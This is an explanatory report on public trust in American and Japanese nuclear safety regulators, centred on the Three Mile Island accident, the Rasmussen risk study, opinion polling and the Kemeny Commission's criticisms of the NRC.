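# Public trust in nuclear safety regulators after Three Mile Island and Fukushima

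## How nuclear safety is regulated and what trust in a regulator means

A nuclear safety regulator is a public body that licenses and inspects nuclear power plants and can shut them down. The company that runs a plant and holds its licence is the operator. The American regulator since 1975 has been the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Japan's main regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) from 2001 until September 2012, when the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced it.

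Two accidents did much to shape what people in the United States and Japan think of their nuclear regulators. On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its fuel melted. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's Pacific coast, and fuel melted in three reactors. Each accident led to an official inquiry that blamed the regulator along with the operator. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island is usually called the Kemeny Commission, after its chairman, John Kemeny. Its report, *The Need for Change* (1979), called for "fundamental changes" in the NRC and, as far as the commission could judge, in the industry. After Fukushima, Japan's parliament, the Diet, created a commission that was harsher in its July 2012 report.

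How safe the plants were, how well the regulator did its job and what the public believed are separate questions, though they are easily confused. Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the Kemeny Commission, distinguished the first two. He listed serious faults in the NRC, but also pointed out that American commercial reactors had run for 480 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) with no identifiable effect on the public's physical health.

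### Why a reactor needs cooling after it stops

In a power reactor, uranium atoms split in the core and release heat, which turns water into steam that drives a turbine. Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds by dropping control rods into the core. The rods absorb the neutrons that keep the reaction going.

A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and release heat as they decay. Just after shutdown, this heat is about 6 percent of the full-power amount, according to the Kemeny Commission. The damaged Three Mile Island reactor made roughly 2,800 megawatts of heat at full power, so 6 percent was around 170 megawatts. The heat fades over hours and days, but water has to keep carrying it away in the meantime. At both Three Mile Island and Fukushima, the chain reaction had already stopped when the fuel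 began to melt.

The fuel in that reactor sits in 36,816 thin tubes of zirconium alloy. If enough water boils off to uncover the tubes, they heat up. At about 2,200°F (1,200°C) the metal starts to react with water, which damages the tubes and gives off hydrogen, which can explode. At about 5,200°F (2,900°C) the uranium fuel itself melts. When fuel melts because cooling has failed, it is called a core melt. If enough fuel melts, it can go through the bottom of the steel vessel that holds the core.

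Even then, the radioactive material may not escape. The fuel tubes are one barrier, and the vessel with its closed loop of cooling pipes is another. The containment building surrounds both. At Three Mile Island, it was made of reinforced concrete and stood 193 feet high, with walls 4 feet thick. How much a core melt harms people nearby depends largely on whether the containment holds.

A dose measures the radiation a plant's neighbours receive, weighted for the harm it can do to the body. Americans usually count doses in millirem, and the Japanese press uses millisieverts. The American fact sheet *Radiation Doses in Perspective* equates one millisievert to 100 millirem, so the figure for the same dose is 100 times larger in a Pennsylvania newspaper than in a Tokyo one. The NRC's *Dose (radiation)* puts the average American's yearly dose at 620 millirem, about half from natural sources (radon,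 rocks, cosmic rays) and most of the rest from medical ones. The X-ray figures below come from the NRC's *Doses in Our Daily Lives*, and the legal limits come from its *Personal Annual Radiation Dose Calculator*.

| Dose | Millirem | Millisieverts |
|---|---|---|
| One dental X-ray | 1.5 | 0.015 |
| One chest X-ray | 10 | 0.1 |
| NRC yearly limit for a member of the public, on top of natural background | 100 | 1 |
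| Natural background, US yearly average | 310 | 3.1 |
| All sources, US yearly average | 620 | 6.2 |
| NRC yearly limit for radiation workers | 5,000 | 50 |

### Who produces the safety evidence and who can check it

The NRC adds that nobody has shown that a yearly dose of 620 millirem harms people. Few readers can test that statement, and the same is true of most claims the public hears about nuclear safety.

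Evidence about a reactor's safety comes first from its operator, which has the design documents and maintenance records and pays for the engineering studies. In Japan, a power company that wants to restart a reactor applies to the NRA, which examines the reactor's safety, as *The Restart of Nuclear Power Plants* from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) explains. METI is a promoter, a ministry or agency whose task is to expand nuclear power. Governments have not always kept promoter and regulator separate. The US Atomic Energy Commission did both jobs before 1975, and Japan's previous regulator, NISA, was part of METI.

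A regulator reviews the operator's work, asks for more when unsatisfied and sends inspectors, but it cannot redo everything. Pigford, who thought primary responsibility for safety lay with the utility, complained in 1979 that too many NRC staff had little practical experience of designing or running the equipment they regulated. Regulation therefore depends on the operator being candid and on the regulator noticing when it isn't. Early in 2026, data irregularities came to light at Chubu Electric's Hamaoka plant. Jiji Press reported in *2026 POLLS* (2026) that the company may have deliberately understated earthquake risks in the NRA's screening, and the affair raised doubts about the screening as well as the plant.

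Citizens cannot observe the hazard directly. Theodore Gross, provost of a college campus near Three Mile Island, described the event to the Kemeny Commission as an accident "we cannot see or taste or smell." A clean safety record is also weak evidence that disasters are rare. Suppose the true rate of disasters in 1979 had been one per 1,000 reactor-years. The 72 American reactors then operating would have produced one about every 14 years, which few people would accept. Yet the chance of getting through the first 480 reactor-years without any would still have been about 62 percent. Engineers therefore use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often accidents will happen from the failure rates of parts and people, but laypeople are even less able to check those estimates.

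So most people judge whoever vouches for the plant, often knowing little about them either. Only 18 percent of Americans surveyed in 2024 knew that the NRC monitors every nuclear plant every day (Bisconti 2024, *Knowledge vs. Facts*).

### Regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that voters know little about most of what a legislature decides because learning about a policy takes effort and the return to any one voter is tiny. He thought industries profited from this ignorance. An industry with large sums at stake has every reason to know the details, and it can offer political parties the votes and the resources, such as campaign contributions, that they need. He concluded that regulation is, as a rule, something an industry acquires, "designed and operated primarily for its benefit." One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics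 Board, which had not let any new trunk airline into the market since its creation in 1938.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. Stigler's article "The Theory of Economic Regulation" became the standard source for the idea, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the term in the article.

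Stigler's original theory fits nuclear safety awkwardly. The industries he described wanted regulation because it kept competitors out, whereas a nuclear operator is more likely to want a weaker rule or a later deadline. His evidence was also loose. He found, for example, that states in the early 1930s allowed heavier trucks where trucking threatened railroads less, and he inferred the purpose of the rules from who benefited. A fifty-year retrospective in ProMarket, the magazine of a University of Chicago centre named after Stigler, lists overclaiming as the first weakness of his article.

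In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a much stricter standard for claims of regulatory capture. Somebody making such a claim must first say what the public interest required, specifically enough that others could prove them wrong. They must then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's. Finally, they must show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket that one could use the statutes to define the public interest, which otherwise sounds like a philosophical question. That is fairly easy for a nuclear regulator, whose legal job is to protect health and safety.

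If a regulator delayed a rule on flood defences for ten years and operators saved money as a result, Stigler would treat that as strong evidence that the industry had captured the regulator. Carpenter and Moss would want the letters and minutes in which operators pressed for delay, and some reason to think the regulator would otherwise have acted. It might have been short of staff or wrong about floods.

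In corrosive capture, an industry gets weaker rules or enforcement than the law intended. Capture can be weak or strong. Under weak capture, the public is still better off with the regulator than without one. Under strong capture, it would be better off with no regulation, or with a new policy and a new agency. Japan chose the second remedy in 2012.

Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard for proving capture may miss real cases, but defend it because loose accusations are much more common. In nuclear regulation, the standard is most likely to miss what their contributor James Kwak calls cultural capture, in which officials who deal with an industry every day come to share its outlook, perhaps without noticing. Carpenter and Moss require the same proof of intent in these cases, but a shared outlook leaves little written evidence, so an agency may regulate badly without meeting their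 standard for capture.

### Trust and trustworthiness

In this report, trust means a person's willingness to rely on what a regulator says about safety without being able to check it. A regulator is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance, whether or not people trust it.

The public can trust a regulator that doesn't deserve it, and an industry may like it that way. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the new federal railroad commission. Olney wrote that it "satisfies the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads," while the supervision was, in his view, almost entirely nominal. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the industry had captured its regulator. Carpenter and Moss object that it proves only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted. Even so, the letter clearly describes how public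 trust can be misplaced.

Conversely, a regulator that does sound work out of sight can lose public confidence. At a hearing of the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026), the committee's senior Democrat complained that some material behind the NRC's rulemaking was no longer public, and said this lowers trust "even if no hidden mischief occurs." The Center on Global Energy Policy (2026) at Columbia University says nuclear power could lose public support if the NRC has lost its independence, or if people merely think it has.

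Confidence in the regulator could plausibly lead to support for nuclear power, but polls on one are a poor guide to the other.

### What the polls measure

Pollsters have asked about support for nuclear energy for decades. The firm Bisconti Research asks whether people favor or oppose "the use of nuclear energy as one of the ways to provide electricity." *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026) reports that 77 percent were in favor in May 2026. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry trade body, commissioned the firm's 2016 poll. Bisconti's polls show more support than Gallup's. In 2025 Bisconti found 28 percent opposed, while Gallup found 35 percent opposed and 61 percent in favor, as reported in *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* (2025).

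Changing the question changes the result much more. When Gallup (2026) asked about "the construction of a nuclear energy plant in your area," 45 percent were in favor and 53 percent against. When Bisconti asked about adding a small reactor beside one of the existing plants nearest to the respondent's home, 70 percent found it acceptable, although for many Americans the nearest plant is far away.

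Support for nuclear power also changes for reasons unrelated to safety. In Bisconti's 2026 survey, 44 percent of those who called energy a very serious problem strongly favored nuclear power, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. In 2025, opposition fell from 28 to 15 percent after the firm showed respondents a single graph of how steadily different kinds of power plant run, with no information about accidents or the NRC. Nagata's *Report on the Results of the Public Opinion Survey on Nuclear Energy* (2026) links growing calls for nuclear power in Japan to worries about energy supply after Russia invaded Ukraine.

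Surveys need a separate question to measure whether people believe the plants are safe. Bisconti Research's 2026 questionnaire includes the question "how safe do you regard these plants?", which respondents answer about the plants nearest to them on a scale from 1 to 7. Other pollsters ask what words people associate with nuclear power, and the answers can be very different from the support figures. In a Japanese survey from October 2017, reported in ERIA's *Public View of Nuclear Energy Today*, 41.1 percent of respondents agreed that nuclear power is useful, but only 1.8 percent picked the word "safe" for it and 68.5 percent picked "dangerous." The organization behind that survey exists to explain the benefits of nuclear energy, so it had no obvious motive to make the result look bad. In the United States, more than half of respondents associate "nuclear" with "dangerous," according to Ruder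 Finn's *Building Confidence in America's Nuclear Future* (2026). This evidence is weaker because it comes from a public relations agency and because the word "nuclear" alone may make people think of bombs as easily as power plants.

Some survey questions do not clearly separate support for nuclear power from trust in its regulator. In Bisconti's 2026 survey, 87 percent agreed with renewing the licences of plants that "continue to meet federal safety standards." That wording assumes that somebody reliable has checked, which a distrustful person would doubt.

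The regular American survey question closest to measuring trust in the regulator has people rate the NRC, among other bodies, as "an excellent, good, fair, or poor source for accurate information on nuclear energy." The NRC ranked in the top five in both *Who Does the Public Trust on Nuclear Energy?* (Bisconti, 2023) and the 2026 survey. This is somewhat reassuring for the NRC, but Bisconti cautions that the ratings may reflect how expert a name sounds more than familiarity with the organisation. Someone could also think an agency gives accurate information but doubt that it would close a profitable plant. The 2017 Japanese survey found that people did not trust experts, utilities or government on nuclear power, though it did not single out the NRA.

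The gap between these measures is clearest around particular plants. Jiji Press reported in *Over 40 Pct Back Restart of Nuclear Plants* (2025) that 44.7 percent of Japanese people supported restarting reactors in December 2025 and 26.1 percent were opposed. A few weeks earlier, Niigata prefecture had asked people living within 30 kilometres of the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant whether the conditions for restarting it had been met, and 61 percent said no, according to Jiji Press's *Over 60 Pct Negative about Restart of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Plant* (2025). The NRA had approved two of the plant's reactors in 2017, but it does not rule on evacuation plans, so some of the 61 percent may have accepted its engineering assessment and still not wanted the plant to run.

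## What Americans were told about reactor safety before and during Three Mile Island

In the 1950s and 1960s, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) vouched for the safety of American reactors while trying to get more built. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 had opened nuclear technology to private companies, and few people objected at first. *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004), a history sponsored by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), cites a February 1956 poll in which 69 percent of respondents had "no fear" of a nuclear plant in their community and 20 percent were concerned. In a national telephone survey in 1960, 64 percent favored using atomic power for electricity and 6 percent opposed it. The trade journal *Nucleonics* suggested in 1963 that public acceptance would not be much of a problem.

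By then, however, fallout from bomb tests had made many people wary of even low doses of radiation. Local fights over particular plants followed, and in the early 1970s the argument turned to emergency core cooling systems, which are supposed to flood a reactor with water if it loses its normal supply. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of two or three hundred members founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), challenged the AEC and the industry over whether these systems would work. Walker thinks the dispute raised the critics' standing because it drew attention to uncertainties that supporters of nuclear power acknowledged, sometimes involuntarily. In late 1972 the group recruited the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who soon told about 3 million television viewers that an accident could be so catastrophic that the benefits of nuclear plants did not justify the risk.

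The AEC was in a poor position to answer doubts about emergency cooling. Early in 1973 it was forecasting that the country would have more than 1,000 reactors by 2000. When it vouched for the cooling, a skeptic could reasonably wonder whether it would ever have said the cooling was inadequate.

Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The AEC's regulatory staff became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975, and its development work went to a new energy research agency. In a reply written after the accident, the NRC said Congress had created it solely to regulate. The split was partly meant to remove a conflict of interest, but President Nixon, facing an oil embargo, also wanted an agency that would license plants faster. Much of the staff stayed the same, and in 1979 the Kemeny Commission still found the AEC's promotional outlook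 among senior NRC officials.

### The Rasmussen report

In 1972 the AEC commissioned a large study of reactor accidents from a team under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. The NRC published the final version in October 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called the Rasmussen report or WASH-1400, after its document number. It was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of commercial reactors. Rasmussen's team estimated how often accidents of all kinds would happen and how many people they would kill, whereas licensing reviewers checked whether a plant could withstand certain severe accidents that engineers had picked in advance.

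The team studied two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and drew event trees for them. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system that should respond. For example, emergency cooling works or fails, then the containment holds or leaks. Each path through the tree is one possible accident. To estimate how often a given system would fail, the team drew a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure to the stuck valves, failed pumps and human mistakes that could cause it. Some failure rates came from nuclear plants, others from other industries or expert judgment.

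Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, and emergency cooling fails one time in 100 when needed. Multiplying these rates gives one break without cooling in 100,000 reactor-years, but only if the two failures are independent. If earthquakes cause most of the pipe breaks and also wreck the pumps, the true figure could be closer to one in 1,000. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The team tried to allow for such failures but had little data.

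The team added up the paths and estimated a rate of about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the 72 American reactors operating in 1979 would have one core melt about every 280 years. The team also concluded that most core melts would kill few people or none, because a disaster would also require containment failure, bad weather and many people downwind.

Few people read the full report, which was thousands of pages long with its appendices. The public mostly heard about its executive summary, which compared reactors with more familiar dangers. The summary estimated that, with 100 reactors running, the chance of an accident that killed 1,000 or more people was about one in a million per year, roughly the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many. It put an individual's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 4,000 for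 a car accident.

These comparisons counted only people who would die soon after an accident and left out later deaths from cancer, which could be far more numerous after a large release. They also compared a count of actual car deaths with a modeled estimate of deaths from reactor accidents that had never happened.

After criticism from the Union of Concerned Scientists and from Congress, the NRC asked a panel under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to review the study. The panel reported in September 1978. It approved of the method and wanted the NRC to use event trees and fault trees more widely. But it thought Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates, and it could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low. It also found the study so hard to follow that outsiders would struggle to check the calculations.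 The panel judged that the executive summary described the study poorly and had lent itself to misuse in arguments about reactor risk.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any past endorsement, explicit or implicit, of the executive summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. This was honest, and it did not mean that reactors were more dangerous than people had thought. But anyone who had found the meteorite comparison reassuring now knew that the regulator no longer endorsed it.

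### What one accident can show about the estimate

The accident at Three Mile Island came ten weeks later. By then, American commercial reactors had run for about 480 reactor-years, according to Thomas Pigford. If the estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years was right, the chance of a core melt by March 1979 was a little over 2 percent.

The table shows the same calculation for other rates, assuming that core melts happen independently and at a constant rate.

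| True rate of core melts, per reactor-year | Expected number in 480 reactor-years | Chance of exactly one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.024 | 2.3% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.24 | 19% |
| 1 in 500 | 0.96 | 37% |
| 1 in 200 | 2.4 | 22% |

A single accident fits a rate of 1 in 200 about as well as a rate of 1 in 2,000, so it is weak evidence of the true rate. It is stronger evidence against 1 in 20,000, because a single core melt was about eight times as likely at a rate of 1 in 2,000. Someone with strong independent reasons to believe Rasmussen's figure could still have blamed the accident on bad luck, but such reasons were hard to claim after the Lewis review.

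Rasmussen's team had studied a Westinghouse reactor and a General Electric one, but Babcock & Wilcox had supplied the reactor at Three Mile Island, so the team's figure might have been about right for the two plants in the study and badly wrong for this one. The accident was consistent with what the team had said about consequences, because the containment kept in most of the radioactive material, as the team expected in most core melts.

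The Reactor Safety Study had found that small leaks and human mistakes contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a huge pipe. The Kemeny Commission later found that the NRC had nevertheless kept most of its attention on large breaks. The accident at Three Mile Island was a small leak that human mistakes made worse.

In 1979 it was unclear whether the accident belonged in this calculation. Six months afterwards, the commission still had difficulty determining the condition of the core. Engineers learned that about half of it had melted only in the 1980s, when they got cameras and tools inside the vessel.

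### Wednesday and Thursday: the company's reassurances

*The China Syndrome* opened in more than 600 American theaters on March 16, 1979. In the film, a television reporter witnesses a near accident at a nuclear plant, which the utility passes off as a routine malfunction. A physicist warns her that a meltdown could make an area "the size of Pennsylvania" permanently uninhabitable. Supporters of nuclear power sent news organizations information packets to rebut the film.

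The operator of Three Mile Island, Metropolitan Edison, had always maintained that its plant was safe overall. But the Kemeny Commission found that the company's weekly press releases had described day-to-day difficulties at the plant's second reactor, the one that later melted. Local news media did not pursue the information and often did not understand it.

At 4:00 a.m. on Wednesday, March 28, a fault cut off the water that carried heat away from that reactor's cooling loop. Pressure in the loop rose, and a relief valve opened as it should have but then failed to close. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the crew took it to mean that the valve was shut. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Emergency pumps started automatically, but a water-level reading made the crew think the system was too full, so they cut the flow.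 More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, but no instrument showed directly that the water around the fuel was turning to steam.

Metropolitan Edison began making statements about the accident before its own staff understood it, but that explains only some of its mistakes. The commission concluded that the company tried to minimize the accident on the first day despite substantial evidence that it was serious. Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor, William Scranton, relied on the company when he told reporters that morning that everything was under control. That afternoon he told them that the situation was more complex than the company had first led the state to believe.

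Thursday was calmer. Company executives held a press conference, and an NRC official told reporters in Harrisburg, the state capital, that people outside the plant were no longer in danger. That assurance lasted until Friday morning. Walker uses the official's statement, "The Danger Is Over for People Off Site," as the title of his chapter on Thursday.

According to the commission, the company lost its credibility with state and local officials and the press over the first three days, partly because it was slow to confirm bad news. Its supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, chose not to comment, even when Babcock & Wilcox officials believed others were giving the public false information.

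### Friday: the mistaken evacuation advice

On Friday morning, March 30, the plant released a burst of radioactive gas. A helicopter crew measured 1,200 millirem an hour directly above the plant's vent stack. At about the same time, NRC staff near Washington had estimated that a release could expose people on the ground to 1,200 millirem an hour. They took the helicopter reading as confirmation, although the gas was far more concentrated above the stack than it would be at ground level. NRC officials then recommended that Pennsylvania evacuate people near the plant.

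Governor Richard Thornburgh did not order an evacuation. State officials doubted the advice to evacuate, and the NRC itself soon backed away from it. On Friday, Thornburgh first advised people within 10 miles to stay indoors, then later advised pregnant women and preschool children within 5 miles to leave. This was a cautious response to contradictory advice, but it must have been hard to interpret for a family living 6 miles away who had heard on Thursday that the danger was over.

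The White House and Thornburgh agreed the same day to limit who could speak publicly about the accident. Harold Denton, who ran the NRC's reactor licensing office, went to the site and from then on issued all statements about the condition of the plant. Only the governor's office would comment on evacuation and other protective measures, and the White House would coordinate comment on federal relief.

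The Kemeny Commission thought this arrangement brought some order to the chaos but pointed to gaps. No single source was responsible for figures on radiation outside the plant, which residents had most reason to want. Metropolitan Edison, which still had to run the damaged reactor, had no defined role in informing the public. Reporters complained that they could no longer check what they heard with several sources, a serious objection because a single spokesman's mistakes could go uncontradicted.

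### The weekend: the hydrogen bubble

The NRC also made the second big error. Some of the hydrogen from the overheated fuel tubes had collected in a bubble at the top of the reactor vessel. Some NRC staff reasoned that radiation was splitting water in the vessel into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the bubble would contain enough oxygen to explode within days. An explosion might have broken open the vessel.

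The experts who feared that the hydrogen bubble would explode were wrong about the chemistry. Radiation does split water, but the water held so much dissolved hydrogen under high pressure that the oxygen recombined with it almost at once and could not build up in the bubble. While the experts were still arguing, NRC officials discussed evacuating people as far as 20 miles away. On Saturday evening a news agency reported that the bubble might explode within days. Denton correctly told reporters that night that there was no immediate danger, but his colleagues near Washington were less sure.

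President Carter visited the plant on Sunday, April 1, and toured the control room. By the end of the day the NRC's experts had largely satisfied themselves that the bubble could not explode, but the commission found that the NRC was slow to confirm the good news. The company had earlier been slow to report bad news, and neither it nor the NRC had told the public the full estimated extent of the damage to the core. As a result, people were more frightened of an explosion than they needed to be and knew too little about the state of the fuel.

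Denton has a reputation as the official who calmed the public. It helped that he was at the plant, understood reactors, and was not from the company. Walker includes a photograph of students with a letter they wrote to him. But liking Denton did not necessarily mean trusting the NRC. Walker grew up in Millersville, about 20 miles from the plant, and recalls that the town did not think highly of the agency after the accident. When he visited shortly after joining the NRC in June 1979, an acquaintance asked him, in a not very friendly tone, what the agency expected him to do for it.

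### How the press reported it

The Kemeny Commission found no systematic cover-up, but it found that neither the NRC nor the company had made specific plans for informing the public in an accident, and that official sources were often confused or ignorant of the facts. Some of the people who briefed reporters lacked technical knowledge, and others often spoke in jargon. Many reporters had no scientific background, and they had particular trouble with radiation releases and with statements about how likely a meltdown or explosion was. The commission judged that many stories about radiation were too garbled to be useful.

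Many people believed that the press had exaggerated the danger. To test this, the commission analyzed the sources quoted in news coverage and found more reassuring than alarming statements about the accident. A separate review of 42 newspapers from around the country found that the vast majority covered the accident much as the wire services, television networks and big national papers did. A few made it look more frightening through their headlines, graphics and choice of material.

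The count is decent evidence against the charge that journalists picked out the scary quotations. It is weaker evidence about how the coverage affected people, because it gives every statement equal weight. One report that the governor wants small children to leave probably matters more to a parent than a dozen officials saying the plant is stable. Some of the reassuring statements were also wrong, so quoting them accurately did not help readers much.

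### Who left

As far as the commission could tell, the radiation did very little harm. One projection it cited was 0.7 additional cancer deaths among the roughly 2 million people living within 50 miles, about 325,000 of whom would eventually die of cancer anyway. The commission explained that 0.7 was an average, with a roughly even chance of no extra deaths and a 35 percent chance of one. It considered the most serious health effect to be severe but short-lived mental stress. In its reply to questions after the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission compared the doses with that from a round-trip jet flight between New York and Los Angeles, which exposes a passenger to about 5 millirem.

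Residents had to decide what to do before they had any of these figures. In July and August 1979, Cynthia Flynn and the firm Mountain West Research surveyed about 1,500 households by telephone for the NRC, asking among other things how people had got their information. Budnitz (1980) summarized the results for Denton in *Research Information Letter # 82*. The researchers called 1,000 households within 15 miles of the plant, including 450 within 5 miles, and the rest up to 55 miles away. The sample was therefore strongest near the reactor, where the effects were greatest. People were recalling events from three to five months earlier, though few would forget leaving home for several days.

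The survey estimated that about 144,000 people left, or 39 percent of those living within 15 miles. Other surveys gave somewhat higher estimates. On average, those who left traveled 100 miles and stayed away for five days, mostly with friends or relatives. Evacuating cost each household an average of $198.

Thornburgh had advised only pregnant women and preschool children within 5 miles to leave. Some of the others who left were their parents, husbands and siblings, but the advice cannot account for most of the 144,000 people who went. The rest may not have believed officials who said they were safe where they were. They may equally have taken the NRC's talk of a wider evacuation seriously and wanted to get ahead of the traffic. Leaving was also a sensible precaution for anyone with a car and somewhere to stay, whatever they thought of the NRC. The commission found that the quality of what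 people are told in an accident affects their "willingness to accept guidance from responsible public officials."

### What the national polls found

In polls by CBS News and the *New York Times*, the share of Americans who approved of building more nuclear plants fell from 69 percent in July 1977 to 46 percent in April 1979, just after the accident. The polls were 21 months apart, so some of the drop may have come before the accident, and *The China Syndrome* had been in theaters for weeks when the second was taken.

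Gallup came closer to measuring confidence in regulation when it asked whether nuclear plants were safe enough under present regulations or should cut back operations until stricter rules were in force. The share who wanted the cutback rose from 40 percent in 1976 to 66 percent in April 1979. The share who thought the plants safe enough fell less, from 34 to 24 percent, so the accident seems to have persuaded more people who previously had no opinion than people who had thought the plants safe enough.

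Even so, people look to a regulator for stricter rules, and many who wanted them did not want to give up nuclear power. *Risk cognition and the public*, a journal article based on surveys of residents within 50 miles of the plant in 1979, 1980 and 1982, found that most of them also wanted nuclear plants to keep running with better safeguards. Most expected one or two more accidents like Three Mile Island in their lifetimes, and thought that the government and the utilities were still losing the public's trust.

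## The Kemeny Commission and its findings on the regulator

President Jimmy Carter created the Kemeny Commission two weeks after the accident. He gave it six months from its first meeting to explain what had happened and to judge the operator, the emergency response, the information that reached the public, and the NRC's licensing, inspection and enforcement. Full-time employees of the executive branch could not be members.

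The chairman, John Kemeny, was a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. Thomas Pigford headed the nuclear engineering department at Berkeley, and Theodore Taylor was a physicist who had spent years at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Anne Trunk was a mother of six from Middletown, near the plant. The commission also included a governor, a union president, a sociologist, a physician, a journalism professor, a Washington lawyer and a former chairman of Texas Instruments.

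The twelfth member, Russell Peterson, ran the National Audubon Society, a conservation group. By the end of the inquiry he expected a much worse accident "somewhere, sometime" and wanted the government to plan for doing without nuclear fission. He complained that no technically qualified critic of nuclear safety had tested the commission's work. His complaint was fair, because Pigford, the nuclear engineer, thought several findings too harsh, and no outside expert was there to argue that they were too mild.

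In May, Congress gave the commission the power to issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath. Its staff of more than 60, whose technical director came from NASA, took more than 150 depositions, and the members held 12 days of public hearings. Some of the most damaging evidence came from NRC officials testifying under oath, which made it hard to dismiss. But the commission had only six months, and Pigford said members had little chance to review the staff reports behind their findings, some of which were unfinished. He also objected that the staff's study of the NRC relied too much on a book whose author never testified.

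### What the commission declined to judge

The Kemeny Commission did not say whether the country should keep building nuclear plants or how safe is safe enough. It also did not compare nuclear power with coal or cover waste disposal and weapons. Because it had studied one plant and its suppliers, it called for fundamental changes in the industry only "to the extent that the institutions we investigated are typical." It put no such limit on its verdict on the NRC, because the same agency licensed every commercial plant.

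Eight of the commission's members defended their report before a joint House and Senate hearing on October 31, 1979, the day after they sent it to Carter. In the transcript, U.S. Congress' *Report of the President's Commission on Three Mile Island Accident* (1980), Senator Gary Hart complains that they had avoided the question on every American's mind, which was whether nuclear plants had become too large and complex to run and regulate safely. But the members disagreed about nuclear power. If they had tried to settle its future, they would probably have split, and the public would have found it harder to see that they agreed about the NRC.

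### The case against the NRC

At one public hearing Roger Mattson, who directed the NRC's systems safety division, used the word "mindset" five times in ten minutes. One of his examples was the assumption that a control-room crew could only make things better. The commission thought the belief that plants were safe enough had grown into a conviction because years had passed without any evidence of harm to the public. Pigford objected that nobody could examine attitudes directly, only actions. His objection is fair, but most of the commission's other evidence did concern actions.

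One was the NRC's focus on large pipe breaks. Regulators and the industry had asked what the worst equipment failure would be and designed plants to survive it. When a large pipe breaks, people have no time to act, so automatic equipment has to respond. A small leak develops slowly enough for the crew to intervene, and their mistakes can make it worse. Anyone who assumed that small leaks were easier to handle had little reason to worry about training or control-room design.

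The crews at Three Mile Island scored above the national average on the NRC's licensing examinations. But a candidate could fail the section on emergency procedures and still pass if their overall average was high enough. The crews' training simulator also could not show the water level rising while pressure fell, the combination that misled them on March 28. The scores therefore indicated that the company had met the NRC's standard, but they were poor evidence that its crews could handle this accident.

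The NRC gave its closest review to equipment labeled "safety-related." The relief valve that stuck open did not have the label because a second valve behind it could block a leak, and the second valve did not have it because the relief valve was in front of it.

When a safety problem affected many plants, the NRC called it "generic" and could license each plant without solving it. In 1976 the NRC's outside technical advisers recommended studying possible accidents further before the second reactor at Three Mile Island went into commercial operation. The staff labeled this a generic issue, and the reactor got its operating license two years later with the issue still open. The Kemeny Commission accepted that it makes sense to solve a common problem once instead of 70 times, but the NRC had no strict procedure for making sure that generic problems were solved.

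The NRC also relied heavily on the industry's own records. Shortly before the accident, the reactor's principal inspector completed an inspection by reading company documents and interviewing staff, without examining any equipment. Companies had to report important incidents, but they had a financial reason not to, because a report could lead to expensive new requirements. The NRC had no systematic way of looking for patterns in the reports it received. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had criticized it for this in 1978. Pigford thought it impractical for inspectors to repeat much of the industry's testing of construction work and preferred careful audits, but this does not excuse an inspector who examined no equipment.

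### The warnings before the accident

The most damaging evidence concerned a September 1977 incident at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor like the one at Three Mile Island. In both cases, a relief valve stuck open and the rising water level misled the crew into cutting the emergency cooling. The fuel at Davis-Besse survived because the reactor was at only 9 percent power and somebody closed the blocking valve after about 20 minutes.

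Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in a memorandum that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core and damage the fuel. He urged the company to send its customers clear instructions, but it did not send any.

Harry McPherson, the lawyer on the commission, told the U.S. congressional hearing how the memorandum got lost. A colleague had asked whether restoring the flow might fill the cooling system completely with water. Months later two employees met at a water cooler, and one asked about the memorandum. "No problem," said the other, meaning that filling the system was safe to do and the instructions could go out. The first man thought he meant they had nothing to tell customers. McPherson was speaking from memory, so he may have made the story neater than the actual events.

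The NRC also investigated Davis-Besse. It published an account under the heading "valve malfunction" that did not mention that the crew had cut the cooling. In 1978 one of its inspectors, whom McPherson named as Creswell, raised that point and spent about five months trying to get his superiors to act. He finally went directly to two of the five NRC commissioners, who met him one week before the accident at Three Mile Island and thought the issue deserved further study.

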